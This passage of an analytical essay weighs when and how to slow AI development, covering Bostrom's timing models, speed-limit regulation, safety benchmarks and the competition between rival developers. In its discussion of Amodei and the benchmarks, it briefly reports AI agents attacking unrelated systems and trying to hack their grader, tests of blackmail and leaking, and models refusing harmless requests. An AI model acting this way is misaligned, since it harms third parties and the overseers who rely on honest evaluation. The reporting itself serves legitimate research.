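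Trammell and Aschenbrenner think good policy would respond to wealth and expected growth rather than follow a fixed calendar. They model a planner who can give up some consumption to lower risk. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner spends more on safety. Risk can then rise at first and fall later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. The prospect of fast growth also makes the future more worth protecting, so the planner spends more on safety at every level of technology. This holds even if the planner cares little about the far future.

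The part of the paper most relevant to AI is probably the one on transition risk, the danger that comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. If the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of development, speed has no direct effect on the total risk. Ten experiments with a 1 percent risk each add up to a risk of about 9.6 percent, whether people do them in one year or ten. If doing several at once is more dangerous than doing them one by one, going faster adds risk, although a better-funded safety policy might offset that.

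In the latest version, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive "and may easily be high". In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they add that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk, because people then never run the most dangerous experiments. In the same passage, they write that when rapid experimentation is especially dangerous, the safest growth rate may be finite, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

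The model therefore gives a good reason not to stop technology in general, but a much weaker reason to hurry AI. The danger from superintelligence is mostly a transition risk, for which the model's result is ambiguous. The optimistic results also depend on a planner who spends the right amount on safety at the right time, and people who want to slow AI usually want to because they think nobody is spending that way.

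### Bostrom's case for hurrying, then pausing

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats deaths from ordinary causes during a delay as its main harm. Neither McAleese nor Trammell and Aschenbrenner count these deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 186 million over the three extra years in the worked example. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that went well could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, so he counts many of those deaths against delay.

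Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that will kill the patient if untreated. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that opponents often make. Delaying the operation makes sense only if the surgeon improves faster than the disease advances.

He calculates from the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work, which he says he might never do. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the chance that the world is a simulation.

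In the simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that with it, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x must be below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to those 40, the limit would fall to 33 percent, or to 67 percent if life afterwards were also twice as good.

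The 97 percent figure has attracted a lot of attention, but it compares launching now with never launching. Nearly everyone who wants to slow AI is proposing something in between, and Bostrom's next model covers that case. It assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, so that a 10 percent rate takes a risk of 20 percent down to 18. These are the delays that give people alive today the longest life expectancy:

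| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The top right figure is 14.3 years in the paper. A commenter who reran the calculation got 31.4, which is what the paper's assumptions imply.)

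Delays are longest when safety progress is slow but useful. A short wait is enough if safety work reduces the risk very quickly, and waiting is mostly pointless if it barely reduces the risk. With no safety progress, the best choice in the model is to launch at once even at a risk of 95 percent, but never to launch at 99 percent.

### Why the answers differ so much

The stopping rule in Bostrom's timing model is almost the same as the one for state risk, but the two differ in how they count the harm of a year's delay. McAleese uses the yearly chance that humanity as a whole is lost, while Bostrom uses the yearly chance that an average living person dies. If that person can expect to live 40 more years at a constant death rate, the rate is 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent a year, about 800 times McAleese's figure for state risk.

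In the next table, AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and only the cost of waiting varies. The table leaves out other transition risks.

| What a year of waiting costs | Rate | Best time to launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| State risk, as McAleese estimates it | 0.003% | when AI risk is 0.03% | 62 years |
| State risk in the worked example | 0.2% | when AI risk is 1.9% | 22.5 years |
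| Ordinary deaths at today's actual rate | 0.8% | when AI risk is 6.4% | 11 years |
| Ordinary deaths, as Bostrom models them | 2.5% | when AI risk is 18.6% | 8 months |

The third row shows a weakness in the model even on its own moral assumptions. At 170,000 deaths a day in a world of about 8 billion, roughly 0.8 percent of people die each year, not the 2.5 percent the model assumes. Bostrom's constant rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years, when most people alive today are still fairly young. Correcting this lengthens the delay from 8 months to about 11 years, or somewhat less because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. So the person-affecting view favours an earlier launch than the impersonal one, but probably not as early as his tables suggest.

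### Refinements to the model

Bostrom adds several complications. Discounting gives less weight to years of life that lie further in the future, so centuries of extra life count for less and caution counts for more. Making life after superintelligence twice as good pushes the other way. Diminishing value means that ten more years matter more to someone who has 30 left than to someone who has 1,390. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. Starting from a risk of 50 percent, and adding one complication at a time, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays:

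| Model | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| And life twice as good afterwards | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| And diminishing value | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

When safety progress is slow, the best delay ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on how much people value the far future. In the last row, the remaining risk at launch is about 48, 21 and 4 percent. Anyone who cares about future generations would consider these risks very high.

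A more detailed version splits the wait into the time before a superintelligence is available and any pause between then and its full deployment. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at the start of the pause, because researchers can study the actual system and use it to help with their work. In one scenario the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. After that it falls at 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five more years and 2 percent from then on. The best pause is about 9 months if the risk is 20 percent today, 1.3 years if it is 50 percent, and 5 years if it is 95 percent.

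Bostrom then lets the decision-maker also speed up development before the system exists. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then pause before launching it. In the same scenario, with a risk of 20 or 50 percent today, the best plan eliminates all five years of development and then pauses for 1.3 years, so the launch comes 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed. At risks of 80 percent or more, speeding up development is no longer worthwhile.

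Bostrom's advice accepts the slowing half of DTD at the moment of deployment and rejects it for the years before. It depends heavily on the windfall, which Bostrom assumes rather than measures. If some safety work must be done in sequence over many years, as Soares thinks, a decision-maker who skips the early years loses work that a 1.3-year pause could not replace. The advice is much stronger if most of the useful safety work needs the finished system.

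He also tests what happens if death rates change before the launch. Early AI systems might make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, and that would favour a shorter pause. Anti-ageing medicine that arrived without superintelligence would favour a longer one. In the five-year scenario with a risk of 80 percent, it would lengthen the best pause from 2.2 years to 7.4, or to about 22 if people discounted the future only a little.

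In another version, nobody knows the risk in advance and safety tests give only imperfect information about it. The best policy is then a rule for responding to test results rather than a fixed launch date. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 percent to 17. In a different scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because good results let people launch sooner. Bostrom notes that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

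The best launch date also differs from person to person. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time left, so he argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch.

Bostrom does not call for abandoning efforts to slow AI, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody can simply choose the date. But he lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. It could come too early and make people less willing to pause later, when it would matter more. It could move the work to less careful developers or into military programmes. Enforcing it might require a powerful control apparatus, and a temporary pause might become a permanent ban. He finds it more attractive for a developer with a clear lead to use some of that lead for extra precautions, since such a pause ends by itself when competitors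 catch up.

### What critics say about the 2026 paper

Most critics object more to the moral view behind Bostrom's paper than to its arithmetic. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the paper counts only existing people, and mostly their well-being rather than what they want, so it leaves out their concern for future generations. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of human extinction in exchange for 1,000 years of life. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

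Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that people should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from one moral view that Bostrom happened to examine.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar complaint when Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong. Kulveit said that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that the paper covers a person-affecting view, which he would not defend as the right view all things considered. He thinks it might be part of a more complicated view, so its implications are worth knowing. He noted that wanting one's children to live is a reason to wait, but wanting to save one's parents is a reason not to. He accepted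 that people would probably quote the paper out of context.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, argued that Bostrom's premise determines the answer before any modelling begins, and that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they weighed all possible future people equally. Habryka agreed that few people weigh them equally, but said this is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. Habryka's point seems stronger, because Bostrom's model depends on that indifference.

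One commenter tested how much the indifference matters. In the case with a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the person-affecting answer is to wait 8 months, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If people would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years, by which time the risk of extinction would have fallen from about 19 percent to 6. With the same sacrifice, every delay in the simple timing model was at least four years. So caring a little about whether humanity continues is enough reason to reject haste, even for someone who isn't a strict longtermist.

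Another objection concerned a footnote in which Bostrom says the model's risk could also represent the expected share of the population that dies. The simple model then treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97 percent of people in exchange for 1,400 years of life for the rest. The commenter thought almost everyone would find that exchange horrible, and that the risk of everyone dying is worse because nobody would be left to rebuild.

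Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that, on its assumptions, a launch raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97 percent, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He built the later models because the simple one leaves out diminishing value and how the benefits and losses are distributed among people. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing a random share of people differently from letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers match.

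The same commenter thought the model might imply waiting forever, because a new generation could run it again each year and get the same answer. But the rule is to launch once the risk has fallen to a certain level, so the objection fails where safety work brings the risk closer to that level each year.

Some critics accepted the paper's moral premise but objected to what it leaves out. One said that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives greatly without superintelligence, although he admits that such progress could make the best date considerably later. Others mentioned preserving people's brains until a safe superintelligence could revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would favour waiting longer, but he thinks that few people would choose to have their brains preserved and that longevity medicine has moved slowly so far. He said that if early AI systems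 speed up longevity medicine, that is one more reason to pause late.

### What people can learn by waiting

A delay can also give people time to find out whether a technology is dangerous. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing from learning by waiting. People learn by doing when they scale a technology up and see what happens, which is risky if nobody can reverse the step. They learn by waiting when they hold the scale fixed and more evidence comes in, such as a side effect that takes years to appear. But waiting postpones the technology's benefits.

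Suppose a technology has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, and that scaling it up brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a harm of 20 if it is dangerous. Scaling it up now has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If people wait a year instead, they lose a tenth of the benefit but find out for certain whether the technology is safe. The expected value is then 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, because they don't scale it up if it is dangerous. But if the chance of danger is only 2 percent, scaling up now is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 8.8. In this example, waiting is better only if danger is likely enough and the year reveals whether the technology is safe.

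In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm decides at each date how far to scale a technology and cannot scale it back later. Nobody knows at first whether the technology is good or bad. The firm takes more risk than is best for society, because it keeps an outsized share of the gains or bears too little of the harm. It may also know things that the regulator doesn't. The regulator can tax the firm, cap the scale or combine the two.

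Their main theorem is that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best result she can guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however much risk it likes. She caps the firm's speed at the rate she would scale the technology herself, given her evidence, and updates the cap as new evidence arrives. She charges the firm nothing for staying below it.

If the firm knows no more than the regulator, she can't do better than the path she would have chosen, and the cap gives her at least that. If the firm knows more and decides to go slower than the cap, society has reason to go slower too, because the firm likes risk more than society does. A second theorem shows that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the cap is the only rule that has the same guarantee and that the regulator would never want to replace later, so she doesn't need to bind herself in advance.

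Koh and Sanguanmoo then add safety work to their model by letting a bad technology become good over time, which is less likely the further it has scaled. The speed limit is still the best rule, and going slowly now provides both information and time to reduce the harm.

Faster safety work can only partly match this benefit of slowing. More researchers can run more tests on existing systems, but they can't make slow side effects appear sooner. However, the theorem is about the form of the rule, not the speed, so the right cap might be close to what firms would choose anyway. If people learn about AI mostly by building it, they would also learn less under a low cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because scaling has since taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They leave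 open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

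## When safety work and capability work cannot be separated

In the rate model, a funder can raise the rate of safety work, s, without changing the rate of capability work, c, and a regulator can lower c without changing s. This is roughly true of work on seat belts and engines, but the two are harder to separate in AI. Some AI safety work can't start until strong models exist, some of it makes models more capable, and AI systems are starting to do both kinds of research.

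### Safety work that needs strong models

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved very little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the question was always what people would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

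He thinks this has changed, because researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how alignment succeeds and fails. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, and he now proposes pacing. He was convinced partly by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody could have observed that in a 2023 model, which supports his point.

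The worked example shows when he would be right. Suppose that 5 of the 8 units of safety work need no strong models, and that researchers can start the other 3 only when capability reaches 7 of the 10 units that make AI dangerous. With s at 1 and c at 2, that happens in year 3.5. A three-year delay could come before that point or after it:

| Three-year delay | Strong models exist from | Danger arrives | Safety work done by then |
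|---|---|---|---|
| None | year 3.5 | year 5 | 5 of 8 |
| Before strong models exist | year 6.5 | year 8 | 6.5 of 8 |
| After strong models exist | year 3.5 | year 8 | 8 of 8 |

With the early delay, researchers finish all the work they can do without strong models in year 5, and then have nothing useful to do for a year and a half. So half of the early delay is as good as a late one, and the other half is wasted. Whether a pause in 2023 would have been wasted therefore depends on whether safety researchers had run out of useful work to do with weak models.

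Some safety work could probably have used extra time in 2023, even without more capable models. The conceptual work that Soares considers the slowest part of alignment needs no models, and cryptographers didn't need a powerful quantum computer to prepare encryption against one. Amodei counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing, and people could have used that time in 2023 too. AI companies could also have brought in outside evaluators then, which is the first step of his plan. His argument that safety work needed more capable models is much stronger for research on how capable agents deceive or cooperate than for safety work as a whole. He also has an interest in the conclusion, since Anthropic was building models in 2023, although the pacing he now proposes would bind Anthropic too.

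Some people go further and argue that the same dependence is a reason to race, since safety researchers would get strong models sooner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls this the safety research dependence argument. It replies that racing leaves researchers less time to make progress at each level of capability, and that competition draws people and computing power away from safety. The reply is convincing for the levels at which models are already worth studying, but less so for weaker models, where extra time helps only if researchers still have work to do.

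The dependence on strong models also means that safety work has to speed up more. In the example without this dependence, raising s to 1.6 was enough. Now researchers have to complete the last 3 units in the 1.5 years between the arrival of strong models and the danger, so s has to reach 2.

Another advantage of a late pause is that safety researchers can keep working on the models that already exist. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a developer whose safety and capability research compete for the same chips. At full speed, the developer puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety, according to figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If it paused capability research, it could double its safety computing by moving a tenth of the freed chips to safety, though a pause would not guarantee that it moved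 them.

### Safety work that speeds up capabilities

Training from human feedback is the usual example of safety research that made AI more capable. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then adjust the first model to score well with the second. Researchers worried about AI safety helped develop the method, because people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write down a rule for it. A model that does what its users ask is easier to control and also a much better product. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and drew a great deal of money and competition into the field.

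It is hard to say how much the method sped up AI. Companies wanted models that follow instructions anyway, so the spillover is only that safety researchers developed the method sooner than others would have, which might be by months or years. Nielsen and many others have argued that some alignment work plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence and may have done harm overall.

To put a spillover into the rate model, let each unit of safety work also add k units of capability, and let b be the rate of capability work from everyone else. Then c = b + ks, and the relative rate is

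s/(b + ks).

More safety work always raises this ratio, but never above 1/k. In the worked example, s starts at 1 and c at 2 whatever k is, and the relative rate has to reach 0.8. If nobody slows the other capability work, safety work has to speed up this much:

| Capability gained per unit of safety work (k) | Safety rate needed | Danger and protection arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | year 5 |
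| 0.02 | 1.61 | year 5 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | year 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | year 4 |
| 1 | 4 | year 2 |

With k at 0.5, raising s to 1.6 would finish only about 7 of the 8 units before the danger arrives. A higher s could still finish all 8, but they would have to be done in four years instead of five, and Soares objects to giving up time for safety progress in this way. If k is 1.25 or more, no increase in safety work is enough.

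Slowing is less sensitive to the spillover. For any k up to 1.25, cutting other capability work by 0.75 units a year is enough, just as it is with no spillover. Above 1.25, slowing fails too, because safety research would bring the danger before the protection even if all other capability work stopped. The only remedy then is different safety research.

The second row of the table is probably closest to the ordinary case. By rough 2022 headcounts, it applies if the 300 safety researchers speed up capabilities only as much as 300 of the 30,000 capability researchers do. A k of 0.5 would mean that safety researchers cause a quarter of all capability progress, which is a lot for a field a hundredth the size of capability research. So the average spillover hardly matters, but a single method that changes how everyone trains models could matter a great deal.

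### What safety benchmarks measure

If methods for making AI safer often make it more capable too, a better safety score may only reflect greater capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this happens. They scored dozens of language models on twelve standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the single scale along which the models differed most. They used each model's position on that scale, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among chat models, as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 100 percent means the same order and −100 percent means the reverse.

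| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena | 79%, 62% |
| Knowing everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Answering hard questions, used in research on supervising stronger AI | GPQA, QuALITY | 78%, 89% |
| Avoiding social bias | CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval | 29%, 33% |
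| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat safeguards) | three kinds of attack | −28% to −43% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −81% to −88% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two ordinary capability benchmarks was 67.5 percent. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. A company could train a bigger model, report its higher score and call it safety progress, a practice they call safetywashing. The scores for answers that people prefer are directly relevant to human feedback, because people prefer competent answers and a benchmark of their preferences therefore largely measures competence.

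The correlations compare finished models, so they show which safety properties improve along with capability, but they don't measure k, how much a piece of safety research sped capability up. A high correlation can be good news, because safety researchers may not need to work on a problem that bigger models solve by themselves. The negative rows matter more for DTD, because those problems get worse as models improve. Ren and colleagues also found that sycophancy worsened in chat models that are weak by current standards, so researchers could learn something about the problem from weaker models.

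Two follow-ups from 2026 support the general finding but complicate it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with rankings on other tests of the same property, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Desai and colleagues caution that safety tests may disagree because a word like "bias" covers several things, not because the tests are bad.

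Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied AI agents using up to 22 models. General knowledge scores correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The negative correlation weakened to −0.16 across 40 models. Models from different companies with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety, which suggests that safety can vary separately from capability, perhaps because of what each developer does. The samples are small, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have shown the cause.

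*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes using such measurements to decide which safety research to fund. Its fund would pay for a project only if the project's measured correlation with capability is below a threshold, because the fund stops working when too much of its money goes to capability. The threshold works much like the limit of 1.25 on k. But the proposed measure is the one from *Safetywashing*, and a project could do well on a benchmark uncorrelated with capability and still give every developer a better way to train models. The measured correlations can also be unstable. In Wang and colleagues' tests, two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 across eighteen.

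### When AI systems do the research

Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt uses the term "safety tax" for how much developers must invest in safety to stay safe at a given level of capability. He argues that most technologies have little effect on people's ability to meet this tax, since better solar panels, for example, don't help anyone do research or negotiate treaties. AI is different, in his view, because AI systems will probably do most capability work and most safety work. The tax rises if they become good at capability research first and falls if they become good at safety research first. Better AI might also help companies and governments reach agreements, and so make a high tax easier to meet.

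In the worked example, suppose safety work has already sped up to 1.6 units a year, so the protection will be ready in time, in year 5. At the end of year 3, 4 units of capability work and 3.2 units of safety work remain. Automation then makes capability work four times as fast and safety work twice as fast. The danger arrives six months later, when half of the remaining safety work is still undone. For the protection to be ready in time, developers would have to do capability work at half its new speed, which is still twice as fast as before automation. That fits Amodei's remark that progress would still seem fast under his plan. If automation instead makes safety work four times as fast and capability work only twice as fast, the protection is ready six months before the danger arrives, and developers don't have to slow capability work.

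Automation may help capability research before safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. An AI system can try thousands of changes to a training method and keep those that raise a test score, but no score reliably shows that a model is safe. Cotton-Barratt adds that good safety work may need a kind of philosophical judgment that capability work doesn't. He expects both disadvantages to fade as AI systems get better at judging work without simple scores.

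He therefore expects the safety tax to peak while AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He thinks that systems about as capable as people have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, and that by the time of strong superintelligence, researchers and AI systems will have worked out much of how to align it. Between those stages, automation could reach one field long before another. He is not very confident of this, but if he is right, the most valuable restraint is a slowdown during that period, which governments and companies need to prepare for in advance.

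Automation also makes it easier to switch from capability work to safety work. Few capability researchers can retrain quickly, but a developer needs only an afternoon to reassign chips that run AI researchers. If output is proportional to computing power, a developer that uses half of its computing power for capability research and 5 percent for safety research could raise the rate of safety progress relative to capability progress by 60 percent by moving 2.6 percent of the total from capability to safety. Capability work would slow by only about 5 percent. This helps only if AI systems can do useful safety research by the time they automate capability research.

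### Telling dangerous technology from protective technology

DTD also needs someone to decide which work is dangerous and which is protective, and the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on the atomic bomb, thought nobody could do this for long. In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) called suppressing particular technologies a false solution. He argued that the parts of technology and science depend on each other so closely that in the long run only stopping all progress would work. Useful techniques also lie very close to harmful ones. For example, he expected people to learn to control the climate, and thought the same knowledge would allow climatic warfare. A ban would have to be worldwide, because the military value of the harmful techniques would reward anyone who broke it. An authority able to enforce such a ban would already have solved the international problems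 that made the technology dangerous.

*Can we survive technology by John von Neumann*, a short commentary, reads von Neumann as thinking that DTD is doomed, and disagrees with him. But his argument is mainly against permanent bans. He cited military secrecy, which he said lasts perhaps half a decade, and guessed that any separation of useful from harmful subjects would break down within a decade. He also granted that a gain of even a few years may matter in military affairs. A few years may be enough when the aim is only to change the order in which technologies arrive, and the delay in the worked example was three years.

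His doubts about prediction are harder to answer. In the closing passage, reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, he writes that most first guesses about how a technology will change society are wrong. His own essay contains an example. He thought people would probably intervene in the climate within a few decades, knowing enough to predict the results. Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), an annotated copy of the essay, notes that six decades later they are not close to doing so.

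Nielsen finds that experts confidently disagree about whether a technology is defensive or offensive. Some say a brain-computer interface is obviously defensive because it could help people keep up with superintelligent AI, while others say it is obviously offensive because a company or government could use it to influence or dominate people. Nielsen thinks this depends on choices developers have yet to make, such as who owns the devices, how secure they are and whether there are open-source versions. Experts were divided in the same way over Reagan's missile shield. Even vaccines, which Nielsen considers protective overall, could help an attacker who vaccinates his own side and then releases the disease. Nielsen recommends that independent people regularly reassess each line of work.

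Alignment research has the same ambiguity. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for controlling an AI system's behaviour in fine detail could make catastrophic misuse more likely, because malicious people can use them too. It recommends looking for methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone such detailed control. *Position* (2026) warns that censors could use alignment methods, but it opposes halting alignment research because misaligned systems already harm people and more autonomous ones could do much worse.

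Misclassifying research does more damage to efforts to slow capability work than to efforts to speed up safety work, if slowing means stopping particular research projects. The worked example starts with one unit of safety work for every two of capability work. Suppose a funder adds 0.6 units of supposed safety work, but half of it is really capability work. The relative rate still rises, from 0.5 to 0.57. If a regulator instead stops 0.75 units of supposed capability work and half of it is really safety work, the relative rate falls to 0.38. The real fields are far more lopsided. On the 2022 headcounts, the funder raises the relative rate as long as more than about 1 percent of the new work is safety work, while the regulator lowers it if more than about 1 percent of the stopped work is safety work.

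A slowdown could, however, delay only the training of stronger models. Safety researchers could then keep studying existing models, and nobody would have to decide whether a given paper on interpretability is safety work. Regulators would still have to define "stronger", and the rule would delay any safety work that needs the next model.

Mistakes in speeding up safety work are also harder to undo than mistakes in slowing dangerous work. If a regulator wrongly stops a project, researchers lose time but can resume it, whereas nobody can withdraw a training method once every company uses it. This risk comes from a few unusually useful discoveries, so counting researchers does not measure it. A safety funder therefore has more reason to worry about one project that could change how everyone trains models than about a hundred that are merely mislabelled as safety work.

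## Whether a slowdown lasts

In the worked example, cutting capability work from 2 units a year to 1.25 delayed the danger from year 5 to year 8. This assumed that c would stay low once lowered, which requires that other developers don't continue at the old speed and that those who slowed down don't catch up later. Safety researchers also have to keep working during the delay, or the extra years are wasted. Raising safety work to 1.6 units a year requires none of this, because researchers then finish the protection in year 5 even if no company slows down. In either case, whoever builds the dangerous system still has to use the protection.

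### When rivals carry on

Suppose that three developers, A, B and C, do capability work at 2, 1.8 and 1.5 units a year, and that a dangerous system threatens everyone no matter who builds it. The fastest developer who hasn't slowed down then sets the date. If a developer who slows goes down to 1.25 units a year, the results are:

| Who slows down | Fastest speed left | Danger arrives | Safety work done by then |
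|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 (A) | year 5 | 5 of 8 |
| B only | 2 (A) | year 5 | 5 of 8 |
| A only | 1.8 (B) | year 5.6 | 5.6 of 8 |
| A and B | 1.5 (C) | year 6.7 | 6.7 of 8 |
| All three | 1.25 | year 8 | 8 of 8 |

B gains no time by slowing alone. A gains about seven months, its lead over B, and would gain no more by stopping altogether. Once A has slowed, B's restraint adds another 13 months, so a company's restraint adds more time when the companies ahead of it also hold back.

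The gain from A's restraint could be smaller than A's lead, because A's customers, investors and staff may move to B and speed it up. It could also be larger if B has been learning from A.

The same arithmetic applies to countries. A law that slowed every American company would gain at most the time China needs to catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) relies on estimates from the AI Futures Project that the United States leads its closest rival by four to eight months, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. These are forecasters' judgments, but they can both be right if the rival makes part of its progress by copying. In the example, a developer six months behind A is 1 unit behind. If half of its progress comes from copying A, its speed falls from 2 units a year to 1 when A stops, and it needs a year to close the gap.

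### Do leads in AI last?

People who oppose slowing AI often say that a slowdown would give the lead to somebody worse. Dario Amodei, who now proposes pacing, told Congress in 2023 that pausing AI would "hand over its power" to adversaries who don't share American values. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) collects many such statements from American companies and politicians, and similar ones from China. He calls the resulting policy of winning first and dealing with safety later the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that it makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead.

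Abiri's main evidence is that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.26 percent in January 2024 to 1.70 percent in February 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index. American developers had about ten times as much computing infrastructure, and private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 against $9.3 billion in China. He thinks the lead shrank anyway because AI knowledge spreads through published models, leaks and people changing jobs, and because the cost of matching a given model falls quickly. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later.

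The percentages don't show how many months of lead a pause could use up. A gap in scores can shrink because both sides are nearing a test's maximum score, even if the follower is still as many months behind. The figures also show Chinese developers catching up but not taking the lead. Still, an estimated lead of four to eight months in late 2026 fits Abiri's view that leads in AI are short.

Short leads weaken the case for racing, as Abiri says, because a country that gives up safety rules gains only a few months. But short leads also limit what a country can gain by slowing down alone, so Abiri's evidence supports a slowdown by both countries much more strongly than a slowdown by one.

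They should also worry less about losing the lead. If Chinese developers could close most of a gap in 13 months, American developers could presumably do the same after a pause that lasted too long. This argument fails if leads start to compound, which may happen when better AI systems do more of the work of building the next ones. Abiri's figures come from before that was common. In Gan's model, AI makes research ten times faster by the end of an 18-month period, so when the leader finishes, a developer six months behind has covered only 29 percent of the distance.

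Abiri also argues that good regulation slows developers very little. In a pilot of a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency, 67 percent of participating companies reported that it streamlined their internal reviews. This is a good reason to adopt such rules, but it isn't an argument for slowing AI. A rule that makes models safer without delaying developers belongs to the part of the principle that calls for speeding up safety. His example of China bears more directly on whether rivals would slow. China's rules held back Baidu's chatbot for roughly six months while regulators assessed it, so the Chinese government has accepted delays to a leading company's product while competing with the United States. But the rules delayed only the chatbot's release, and Baidu could keep developing models while it waited.

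### What piles up in the meantime

Even if everyone joins a slowdown, inputs such as chips can pile up while it lasts and allow a sudden catch-up when it ends, which would partly undo the slowdown. This stockpile is called an overhang.

Suppose all developers in the worked example stop capability work from the end of year 1 to the end of year 4, missing 6 units of progress. If no stock builds up during the pause, they resume where they stopped and the danger arrives in year 8. If the stock lets them make up half of the missed progress at once, the danger arrives in year 6.5. If it lets them make up all of it, the danger arrives in year 5, the same year as without a pause.

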